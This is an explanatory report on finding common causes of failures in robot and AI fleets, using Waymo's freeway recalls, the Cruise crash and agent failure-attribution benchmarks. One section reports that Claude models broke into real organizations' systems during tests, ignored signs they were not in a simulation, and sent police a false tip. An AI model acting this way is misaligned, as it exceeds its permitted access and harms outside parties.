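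The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They may have limited reach in robotics, because the main technical requirements for AI with a safety function in machines have fallen under the EU's machinery rules instead since July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

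## Testing whether several failures have one cause

After limiting the fleet and saving the records, an investigator with several failures on hand needs to find out whether they belong together. The work usually goes in this order:

1. Define the event to count.
2. Search past records for more events of the same kind.
3. Count the exposure, including the occasions that ended well.
4. Compare failure rates between groups of machines.
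5. Weigh the possible explanations.

Someone who compares groups first and settles the definition later may, without meaning to, pick the definition that makes the suspected release look worst.

### Defining the event and finding more examples

A useful definition of the failure describes what the machine did and leaves out the suspected cause. An investigator can check "a driverless car entered a closed freeway lane" against camera images and the road agency's list of closures. "The car did not recognize the cones" assumes a cause, and a search for it would miss any car that recognized the cones and drove between them anyway.

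Investigators can also define a failure too narrowly. In its recall report on school buses, Waymo describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on too early. A search for exactly that behavior would miss a car that never slowed down.

Complaints are a poor substitute for searching the logs, because a car that drives through an empty work zone at 3 am may disturb nobody. If the two methods find events independently, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many events both have missed. Suppose an automatic search of the logs finds 30 events, complaints reveal 20, and 12 appear on both lists. Complaints then caught 12 of the 30 events found in the logs, or 40 percent. If they also caught 40 percent of all events, the total is 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. The two lists together hold 38 different events, so about 12 are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because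 both methods tend to miss quiet events.

### A search through the records of one family of AI models

Software agents are easier to investigate than robots because the operator can keep a transcript of everything a copy read, wrote and did. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched such transcripts in a series of investigations in 2026, starting with those from cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covers three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to an organization's real systems.

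That first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed the model had internet access, according to SecurityWeek. It left out a separate batch, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Scanning that batch turned up a fourth case, from January, which even a perfect search of the original transcripts would have missed.

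The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic also widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Dividing four cases by 481 million would give a meaninglessly low failure rate, since a model with no connection to outside systems cannot break into one. The total also depends on whether cases or runs are counted. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four separate runs, so counting runs would give at least seven.

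On October 9, Anthropic reported a different group of events, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites during tests and internal use. The company sorted them into four types and judged that the cases found so far had done little harm, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. In one case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, according to the police department's account in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A search of cybersecurity tests would not have covered this case, because the model had been doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. A search for broken instructions might also have missed it, since the model's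 instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

All four break-ins happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a wrong setting had connected the models to the open internet although their instructions described a simulation. Several different models were involved, which suggests that the setup was the cause. But the setup may only have determined which models had the opportunity to break in. Anthropic also found two recurring problems in the models' behavior. They tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

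To separate the two influences, an investigator would need runs in which a model had the same accidental connection but did nothing harmful. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has access to transcripts from outside the incident period, which may include such runs.

### Counting exposure

Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). This can happen when a fleet's mileage grows faster than its number of crashes. For example, if a company goes from 20 crashes in 5 million miles to 60 crashes in 20 million, its rate drops from four per million miles to three.

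Miles driven are a sensible measure of exposure for crashes in general, but for entries into closed lanes, the exposure is the number of closed lanes and ramps that the cars approached. If the software logs a closure only when it recognizes one, the cars' own logs will omit the closures it failed to recognize. Matching the cars' recorded positions against the road agency's schedule of closures avoids this problem for planned work, but not for emergency closures.

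### Waymo's freeway recall

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times. The main source is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA and later amended.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 | One entry into a planned freeway construction zone in Phoenix |
| April 19 | Five more entries in Phoenix |
| From April 20 | Waymo reviews the six events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars respond to closures |
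| May 18 | Seven cars enter freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, until it can find and address the causes |
| June 8 | Waymo decides on a recall |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs corrected software |
| June 25 | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| July 30 | Waymo announces the return of freeway service, starting in Phoenix |

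The cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking ramps as closed, and those in the Bay Area drove between cones closing off the adjacent lane. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes an account from Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, who said his car sped up among construction signs, with police in the distance.

Waymo attributed the failures to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. It left the form's separate cause field blank. The recall covered all 3,871 driving systems capable of driverless freeway travel, and Waymo estimated that every one had the defect.

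The corrected software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. It also improves the response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures in advance and to let remote assistants do more for a car that has entered one. NHTSA's June 17 letter to Waymo, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), still described the remedy as under development, but Waymo later said installation had begun on June 16.

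The two dates for the return to freeways may differ because Waymo resumed driving there without paying passengers in June and opened the service to the public later. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports only the July announcement.

### Were the 13 events independent?

The period from April 11 to May 18 has 38 days, counting both ends, so the average was 13 ÷ 38, or about 0.34 events a day. If events happened independently and were equally likely on every day, the chance of exactly k events on a given day would be

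e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!,

where m is the daily average and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Adding the terms from k = 7 upward gives 0.00000008, or 8 in 100 million.

This figure somewhat understates the probability of such a cluster occurring by chance, because we picked out May 18 only after seeing the data, and seven events on any other day would have been just as striking. The probability that chance alone would put seven or more events on at least one of the 38 days is about 3 in a million.

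The calculation also makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that 13 is the full count, but Waymo mentions "these and other events" in explaining its decision of May 19, so there may have been more. The second is that the cars met the same number of closures every day, which they did not. Both dates in Phoenix fell on a weekend, when planned freeway work is common. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that the April restriction applied to Phoenix, which would have reduced exposure there while the Bay Area cars kept using freeways. The table shows how much errors in these assumptions could change the result.

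| Assumption | Seven or more events on a given day | On at least one day |
|---|---|---|
| 13 events, 38 equal days | 8 in 100 million | 3 in a million |
| 26 events, 38 equal days | 8 in a million | 3 in 10,000 |
| 13 events, all possible on only 10 of the days | 4 in 10,000 | 4 in 1,000 |

Uneven exposure makes the cluster thousands of times less surprising, but independent bad luck is still an unlikely explanation.

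The test does not show what connected the events. If road workers had placed cones badly at one site, seven cars could have entered it on the same day, and careful human drivers might have done the same. The recall report does not record whether the seven cars entered one site or several. The cars had the same software on days without incidents too, so the cluster mainly shows when many of them encountered a trigger.

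It would help most to know how many cars passed the closure correctly. If many did, the investigator should look for something the seven had in common, such as a truck in the next lane. Waymo has not published this number or the number of human drivers who entered the same lanes.

### Comparing failure rates between groups

If only part of a fleet has a shared fault, that part should fail more often, so investigators can compare machines by software release, hardware batch, place and time. The usual measure is the rate ratio, which is one group's failures per encounter divided by the other's. For example, a company could compare two software releases by how often cars running each one enter a closed lane when they encounter one.

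| | New release | Old release |
|---|---|---|
| City A | 16 in 4,000 closures (4 per 1,000) | 2 in 500 closures (4 per 1,000) |
| City B | 1 in 2,000 closures (0.5 per 1,000) | 2 in 4,000 closures (0.5 per 1,000) |
| Both cities | 17 in 6,000 closures (2.8 per 1,000) | 4 in 4,500 closures (0.9 per 1,000) |

For both cities together, the rate ratio is about 3.2. To judge how far chance could have moved it, the investigator calculates a 95 percent confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true ratio in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. With a failures in one group and b in the other, its approximate limits are

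rate ratio ÷ e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)) and rate ratio × e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)).

For 17 and 4 failures, the interval runs from about 1.1 to 9.5. It lies entirely above 1, so the new release appears to be worse.

But within each city the two releases failed at exactly the same rate. The new one looks worse overall only because the company used it mostly in City A, where closures are harder to handle. Comparing the releases within each city removes this error but leaves fewer failures in each comparison. City A has only two failures under the old release, and the interval for that city alone runs from about 0.2 to 4.4, so the new release could still be several times better or worse.

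Hardware batches pose the same difficulty, because a company often sends cars from one production run to the same depot. Time of day does too if most closures happen at night. An operator can avoid much of this by randomly choosing which cars in each city get a new release first, so that place and time affect the updated cars and the others about equally.

The more groups an investigator compares, the more likely it is that at least one will look faulty by chance. Suppose an investigator tests six releases, ten hardware batches, 12 districts and four times of day, 32 groups in all, and flags any result that would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. Even if nothing is wrong with any group, the chance of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81 percent, if the tests are independent. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so that the investigator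 flags only results that would occur by chance less than about 0.16 percent of the time, but this makes real differences easier to miss. If waiting is safe enough, the investigator can instead treat the flagged group as a guess and test it alone on the next month's data.

### Telling a cascade from a common cause

In a cascade, the earlier failure must have had a way to affect the later one and enough time to do it. Suppose a delivery robot stops after the robot ahead has blocked it for five seconds. If 50 robots in a line all stop within one second, blocking can't explain it, and a server command or a lost signal is far more likely. If they stop one by one, starting from the front and at least five seconds apart, blocking fits well. The intervals are informative only if they are larger than the clock error.

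The order in which robots stop can be evidence even when their clocks are too inaccurate to give exact intervals. Suppose eight robots are parked in a row and, after the first stops, each later one to stop is next to one that has already stopped. Only 128 of the 40,320 possible orders fit this pattern, so a random order would fit it about 0.3 percent of the time.

A moving outside cause can produce the same pattern. Rising water, for example, would stop the robots one after another as it reached them, even if none affected its neighbor. The investigator therefore needs evidence that one robot affected the next, such as a message, a collision or a blocked path.

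Investigators could do a similar check on the seven cars in the Bay Area. If the first car had knocked cones aside, it would have opened a gap for the next, and part of the cluster would be a cascade. Waymo has not suggested that this happened. Camera images from the later cars would show whether the cones were still standing when each car arrived. If they were, each car went in because of how its own software interpreted the scene.

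### Grouping failures by their recorded signature

Thousands of failure reports from a fleet are too many for people to read one by one. Software can sort them by signature, a short set of recorded details that tends to be the same when the cause is the same. A crashed program's signature may be its name, its version and the place in the code where it stopped. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes how Microsoft used such signatures to sort billions of error reports from Windows computers into groups it called buckets.

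Bucketing goes wrong in two ways. One fault may crash a program in several places, so its reports fall into several buckets and look like many small problems. Two faults may also crash the program at the same place and end up in one bucket. Repairing the first then seems to have failed, because the second keeps producing reports.

Dang, Wu and colleagues tested a finer method in *ReBucket* (2012). When a program crashes, the computer can record the call stack, the list of functions that were running, with the latest at the top. The method groups crash reports with similar stacks, giving the most weight to matching functions near the top, which are closest to the crash. On reports from five Microsoft products, it scored about 0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect grouping. The score falls when the method splits one fault's reports or mixes reports of different faults. It scored higher than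 the earlier methods it was compared with, but an investigator would still have to correct some groups by hand.

A bad decision usually doesn't crash a robot's software, so the failure's signature has to describe the decision. For a car that entered a closed lane, useful details would include the software release, whether the system had recognized a construction zone, which other hazards it was avoiding, and the speed it chose. Waymo's recall describes two failures that these details would separate. A car may have a perception problem and never recognize the zone, or it may recognize the zone but weigh the hazards wrongly and drive in to avoid something else. Sorting the 13 events this way would show whether Phoenix and the Bay Area had the same problem or two problems that looked alike from outside the car.

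### Finding the odd machine by comparing it with its peers

Comparing each robot with the rest of the fleet helps engineers find local faults, such as a worn motor or a displaced camera, without knowing in advance what a healthy reading looks like. If 99 robots draw about the same current to lift a box and one draws 30 percent more, that robot is worth inspecting.

In *Self-monitoring for maintenance of vehicle fleets* (2018), Rögnvaldsson, Nowaczyk and colleagues compared 19 Swedish city buses with one another over almost four years. Each bus summarized its own sensor readings, for example as a chart of how often a pressure took each value. A central computer measured how much the summaries differed, picked the most typical one, and scored each bus by the share of the fleet whose summaries were further from the typical one than its own. A score near 0 means that almost no other bus was as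 unusual.

A single low score means little, because some bus has to be the most unusual every day. A healthy bus should get high and low scores about equally often, with an average near 0.5. Over n independent days, the standard deviation of that average is

√(1 ÷ (12 × n)),

which is about 0.053 for 30 days. A bus that averages 0.3 for a month is nearly four standard deviations below normal, and a healthy bus would do that by chance less than once in 10,000 months. The days are not fully independent in practice. A bus that always drives the hilliest route may get low scores all month with nothing wrong.

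Such comparisons can give early warning. In an eight-month field test, Byttner and colleagues found unusual readings connected with broken wheel-speed sensors, in some cases several months before the breakdown (*A field test with self-organized modeling for knowledge discovery in a fleet of city buses*, 2013).

Comparing the robots in a fleet with one another almost never reveals a fault that they all have. If every robot runs a model that misjudges closed lanes, they all make the same mistake and none stands out. If most of the fleet has the fault, the healthy robots look abnormal. An investigator who suspects a shared fault therefore has to compare the fleet with something outside it, such as an earlier release, another company's robots or human drivers.

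### Weighing the explanations

By this stage the investigator usually has several explanations that fit the bare count of failures. They differ in what else they predict. For the seven cars in the Bay Area, the main candidates would be these:

| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| The site was confusing to everyone | Human drivers entered too, and the entries ended when workers moved the cones |
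| The software has a weakness | Cars also fail at other sites, where few human drivers do |
| Closures were missing from the cars' maps | Cars enter unlisted closures and avoid listed ones |
| One car opened the way for others | The first car met standing cones, and later cars met a gap |

The investigator can weigh the explanations using numbers. Suppose the first two, a confusing site and weak software, seem equally likely at the start. The chance that at least one human driver also entered the site that night is perhaps 80 percent if the site was confusing and perhaps 10 percent if the software was weak. The road crew saw no human driver enter. That observation had a probability of 20 percent under the first explanation and 90 percent under the second, so the odds are now 90 to 20, or 4.5 to 1, in favor of weak software as the cause. The percentages are judgments, but writing them down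 lets a colleague dispute them one at a time.

The explanations can also be true together. A confusing site may trigger a weakness in the software, and this is probably the usual case in a fleet.

The strongest published evidence against blaming one bad site is that incidents occurred in several places. Phoenix had six incidents before the Bay Area's seven. On November 5, months after the recall's remedy, three more Waymo cars entered an active closure on U.S. 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on another freeway, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken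 corrective action for those in May, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports.

On November 19, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. It reported no related collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles.

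The November events could come from a part of the old fault that the update did not fix, from a different fault with the same visible result, or from a defect that the update introduced. There were three known entries in the 19 weeks after Waymo began returning to freeways, a much lower rate than 13 in 38 days, but the public does not know how many closures the cars met in either period. Comparing the signatures of the spring and November events would narrow the possible causes, and replaying the November recordings through the old and new software could narrow them further.

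## Finding the component at fault

An investigator who suspects a shared fault still has to find the part of the system that contains it. It makes sense to start with tests that need only saved recordings, then run tests that need actual machines, and leave searches that take hundreds of runs until last.

### Replaying the recording

In a replay, engineers run recorded sensor data through the software again to see whether the failure recurs. They use the software release, settings, calibration and map that the machine had at the time, which is one reason to save these before anything restarts. If the software again plans a path between the cones, they can study the failure at a desk as often as they like. If it doesn't, the recording lacks something that mattered, such as a message from a server, a random number, or a processor so busy that it finished a calculation too late.

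The engineers can then replay the same recording through another release. Suppose Waymo did this with its freeway recordings from November. If the releases from before and after the summer's update both plan a path into the closed lane, the update left part of the old fault in place. If only the updated release does, the update probably introduced the problem.

A recording does not change when the new software makes a different decision. Suppose the original car kept driving at 20 m/s, and in the replay the new software brakes at 4 m/s². The braking car would be 2 m behind the recorded position after one second and 18 m behind after three, but the camera images would still show the view from the recorded position. Replay is therefore a good test of what the software perceived and of its first decision, but a poor test of how the event would have ended.

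### Changing one factor in a simulation

In a simulation, the scene responds to what the car does. Engineers rebuild the street, the cones and the other vehicles from a recording of the failure and check that the simulated car fails as the real one did. Then they change one thing at a time. If the car enters the closed lane only when a truck is driving beside it, the truck is part of the trigger.

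Changing one condition at a time can mislead investigators when either of two conditions is enough to cause the failure. Suppose heavy rain or low sun alone can make a camera miss the cones, and both were present during the event. Removing only the rain or only the sun wouldn't prevent the failure, so an engineer who tried one change at a time would wrongly rule out both. Testing every combination avoids this error, but ten factors that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations.

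The result also depends on how realistic the simulation is. Simulated drivers may brake where real ones would not, and a learned model may react differently to simulated images than to camera images. Investigators need to check a cause found this way on a test track, or at least against recordings of similar events.

### Swapping parts and software

Suppose two warehouse robots run the same software release, and only one drops parts. A technician swaps their cameras, recalibrates both robots and repeats the task.

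| Result after the exchange | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The other robot now drops parts | The camera that moved is faulty |
| The same robot still drops parts | The fault is elsewhere in that robot |
| Neither robot drops parts | Unplugging the camera fixed a loose connector, or recalibration corrected a wrong setting |
| Both robots drop parts | The robot has another fault besides the camera, or the exchange caused a new one |

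A technician who swaps a part between a failed robot and a working one has to test both afterward. Someone who only put a new camera in the failed robot and saw it recover would blame the old camera, even if the real problem was a loose plug that was secured when the new camera was connected.

Software is easier to exchange because engineers can copy it exactly. They can compare the two robots' files and then load the failed robot's settings onto the sound one. In a case like Tai's mismatched movement limits, the sound robot would start to miss its targets, although its model and hardware had not changed.

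Exchanging parts between two machines can't reveal a fault that both have. To find such a fault, the investigator needs a machine that differs in the suspected part, such as one from another hardware generation.

### Searching the changes by halves

If an earlier release handles the same recording correctly, one of the changes made since then probably introduced the fault. If there are 256 changes, the engineer builds a version with the first 128 and tests it. If that version fails, the change responsible is among those 128; otherwise, it is among the rest. Each test halves the number of candidates, so eight tests are enough to find it.

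Programmers call this search bisection, and Git, a widely used program for tracking versions of code, has a command for it. *Time Travel* (2025) explains that bisection requires every version before the responsible change to work and every version from that change onward to fail.

A failure that recurs only some of the time makes the test unreliable, because a faulty version can pass. If a faulty version fails in one replay out of five, the chance that it passes n replays in a row is

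0.8^n.

The chance of missing a fault is 1.15 percent after 20 replays and 0.92 percent after 21. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the engineer needs 21 replays without a failure before treating a version as sound. Eight steps can therefore take up to 168 replays, but the average is about 104 because a faulty version usually fails within the first few replays and the engineer can then move on. The chance of at least one miss over the whole search can still reach about 7 percent. Keeping it below 1 percent takes 30 replays per step.

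If the engineer accepts even one faulty version as sound, only later changes remain as candidates. Every later version contains the fault and fails, so the search ends at the first change after the missed version, even though that change had nothing to do with the problem. Before accepting any result, the engineer should therefore rerun the last passing version many more times. A version with this fault would pass 50 further replays only about once in 70,000 tries.

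Each test of a large system can take a lot of resources. *BISCEPTER* (2026) describes a search that chooses the next version to test based on where the faulty change is likely to be, rather than always choosing the middle one. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the fault came in with the last 32 of the 256 changes. Testing the version just before those 32 leaves five more tests if the guess is right and up to eight if it is wrong. Including that first test, the search takes about 6.6 tests on average instead of eight, but it can take nine.

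Halving also misleads when an old feature and a new change cause the failure together. For example, a planning rule may have always let the car drive past anything labeled "temporary". The rule does no harm for years because the perception software never gives cones that label. Then an engineer changes the software to label cones "temporary", and cars start driving between them. The failures begin with the version that introduced the new labels, so the search ends there, even though the new labels may be a sensible improvement. Undoing them stops the failures but leaves the old rule in every car, where another change can trigger it. Waymo's school-bus fault also had a two-part cause.

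If a failure has a two-part cause and both parts are new, the search finds whichever came later. To check whether a suspected change causes failures only in combination with an older feature, engineers can keep the change and alter the older features it interacts with, one at a time. If removing an old planning rule, for example, also stops the failures, the cause has two parts, and repairing the rule may be the better remedy.

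### When the suspect is a learned model

A halving search sometimes ends at a change described only as "new model weights". Retraining may have altered billions of numbers at once, and no single number corresponds to a rule about cones. Engineers also can't get a useful test by loading half of the new weights into the old model, because training adjusted the weights to work together.

Investigators can instead test the training data. If the new model learned from an extra batch of recordings, they can retrain it without the batch and see whether the failure disappears. This is expensive, and one comparison isn't enough, because two models trained on the same data can behave differently if they start from different random numbers. If three models trained with the batch fail 29, 30 and 34 of 100 test scenes, and three trained without it fail 8, 9 and 12, the batch clearly matters. A single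 pair that failed 12 and 8 scenes would show very little, since models trained on the same data can differ by that much. Removing a batch also can't help if the failure occurs because the situation was missing from the data.

An easier test is to alter the model's input. The robot-arm experiment did this by removing the instructions, and the model worked about as well without them, which showed that it was not using them. An investigator could likewise erase a truck from a camera image and see whether the planned path changes. But the model has never seen anything like the edited patch, which could change the path on its own, so the investigator should also erase something irrelevant of the same size and compare the results.

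Researchers can also read and alter the numbers inside a model while it works. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied seven small language models that read the log of a failed job and named the step that went wrong. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use only a model's internal numbers, to pick out the faulty step. On the shorter logs, the probes were right in 37 to 48 percent of cases, compared with only 11 to 24 percent for the models' written answers, even with the best of three ways of asking.

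A probe can show that information is present inside a model, but not that the model uses it, so Zheng and colleagues also intervened on attention heads, the small units that determine what earlier text a model draws on. One group of heads tended to focus on the faulty step, and another contributed most to the answer. The researchers took the step that the first group focused on and added a signal for it to the second group. Every model improved, and the share of correct answers rose to between 22 and 38 percent. Part of the weakness therefore lay between finding the step and writing the answer.

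The researchers used labeled examples to train the probes and choose the heads, so both may partly reflect where mistakes usually occur in a log. Still, the same two tests would suit the open question in Waymo's freeway recall. If a probe found a signal for the construction zone inside the driving model but the car had still driven in, engineers could strengthen that signal and see whether the car stopped.

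### The Cruise collision of October 2, 2023

The fullest published analysis of how a robotaxi's components contributed to an accident concerns a crash involving a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. At about 9:30 pm in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the driverless Cruise car, which had no passengers. The Cruise car hit her, stopped on top of her, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

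Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into one timeline. The times below are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead, and the car is accelerating at 5.5 mph |
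| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane, and the car is at 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane |
| −2.0 | The car's software stops tracking her steadily |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
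| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged the pedestrian mainly because its software misclassified the impact. The software worked out where a collision had occurred from the objects it had been tracking just before. The car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car could have made an emergency stop in place, but that it mistook the frontal impact for a side collision and moved on.

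A location error contributed to the dragging. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the curb. With a correct position, it might have had no reason to pull over. A left-side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car stopped only because the software reacted to the wheels slipping against her body. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

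Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Every component worked as designed, but the design could not handle the situation. Swapping parts with another Cruise car would not have revealed the fault, because the other car had the same design.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. According to Carrier Management, Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman points to Exponent's own data, which show that nearly five seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. The software did not account for that possibility. The car was also still accelerating while she crossed its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

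Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. It was then moving at 18.4 mph and had 21.5 feet to stop. That takes an average deceleration of about 5.2 m/s², or 6.9 m/s² if the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond. Good brakes can do that on a dry road, but few human drivers would have reacted fast enough. The second movement is much harder to defend, because the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anybody could advise it, and waiting a minute would have done little harm. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking.

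Remote assistants connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded Cruise cars blocking traffic may have led the company's designers to favor pulling over quickly. He argues that a car should wait for a person's advice after hitting something that might be a pedestrian.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers the collision detection software in 950 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. In a statement published by Autonomous Vehicle International, the company said the software could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was. Cruise had already sent a correction to its supervised test cars. As Cruise described it, the recall addressed the response after a collision, but not the late braking or the failure to anticipate the first crash.

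### What Cruise told the regulators

By the morning after the accident, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some of those who briefed officials that day. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, concludes that the staff meant to disclose the dragging by playing a 45-second video and letting it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging.

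NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours. But Koopman recounts that Cruise's first two written reports to the agency did not mention the dragging, which appeared only in the third, on November 2. Journalists saw a video that ended at the impact or just before it. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

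Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They did not interview the regulators, and they could not establish which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles. The firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors. Smith (2024) observes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors. Koopman recommends assuming that both commissioned reports show Cruise in the most favorable light possible. On that assumption, the reports' admissions, such as the one about the attentive human driver, are more convincing than their excuses.

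The omission also mattered for finding the fault, because the video that journalists saw made the accident look like bad luck. Only the footage after the impact revealed a defect that all 950 cars shared. Cruise kept its fleet running after the accident, and its chief executive called the event an extremely rare "edge case".

### How well AI systems find the faulty step

Software agents often work in teams, and a team's log can be too long for a person to read after every failure. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the other agents passed the mistake on to the final answer. An automated investigator has to name the agent that misread the result and the step where it did so. The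 usual definition of the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and step. Of these runs, 126 come from automatically generated teams and 58 from a hand-designed team, whose logs are about three times as long. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, cite the benchmark's original scores for identifying the responsible step as 25.5 percent for the automatically generated teams and 8.8 percent for the hand-designed one.

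Scores have roughly doubled since, partly because models improved and partly because researchers organized the logs better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) gave the model Opus 5 the same automatic runs in several forms. It found the right step in 46 percent of the runs from the raw logs, and in 55 percent when it could explore a graph of which steps had used which earlier results and check the graph against the log. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also traces how an error travels from step to step. The *BLADE* system also checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received. The table gives percentages. Where researchers reported the two sets of runs separately, the figures for all runs combine them.

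| System | Right step, automatic runs | Right step, hand-designed runs | Right step, all runs | Right agent, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2025 scores | 26 | 9 | 20 | – |
| Opus 5 reading the raw log, Bakish and colleagues | 46 | 22 | 39 | 62 |
| Opus 5 exploring a graph, Bakish and colleagues | 55 | 29 | 47 | 69 |
| *BLADE*, Guo and colleagues | 54 | 31 | 47 | 64 |
| *DeFA*, Deng and colleagues | – | – | 53 | 72 |

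The best system names the wrong step nearly half the time, but it comes within three steps of the right one in 72 percent of runs. It can therefore still save a person a lot of reading.

Small differences between systems mean little, particularly on the hand-designed runs. When Zheng and colleagues asked Opus 5 directly, it scored 36 percent on those runs, well above the 22 percent in the table. But their percentages correspond to only 28 runs, so each run changes the score by 3.6 points. Larger models also don't always do better. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly adapted a small model and the software around it to this task. The resulting system named the right agent in 68 percent of the hand-designed runs, compared with 60 percent for the best of five larger models asked directly.

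Systems do much better on errors that researchers have planted. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting one error. On 300 of its text runs, the method of Deng and colleagues found the right step in 80 percent. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Some logs also contain clues to where the error was planted. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs from one agent system, a progress record differed from the log only at the planted error. They removed such clues before testing and still reached 81 percent on that system's runs.

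Simple guessing can also produce high scores. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that fail without any error message. Always naming the last step, without reading the log, was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on their data. In most of these failures the agent gave up, so no single action had ruined the task, and by convention the labels marked the point where it gave up. When the researchers replayed 596 failed runs, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66. On other data, they found that several published systems clearly beat such guessing. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on several benchmarks, predictors that never compared one step with another could match or beat the model GPT-4.1.

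People do not always agree on what caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three people marked the steps they thought caused each failure. Of the steps that at least one person marked, only 16 percent were marked by all three, and 56 percent were marked by just one. The labelers in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) agreed more. Before discussing the uncertain cases, they scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A system that disagrees with a benchmark's label may therefore have found another defensible cause.

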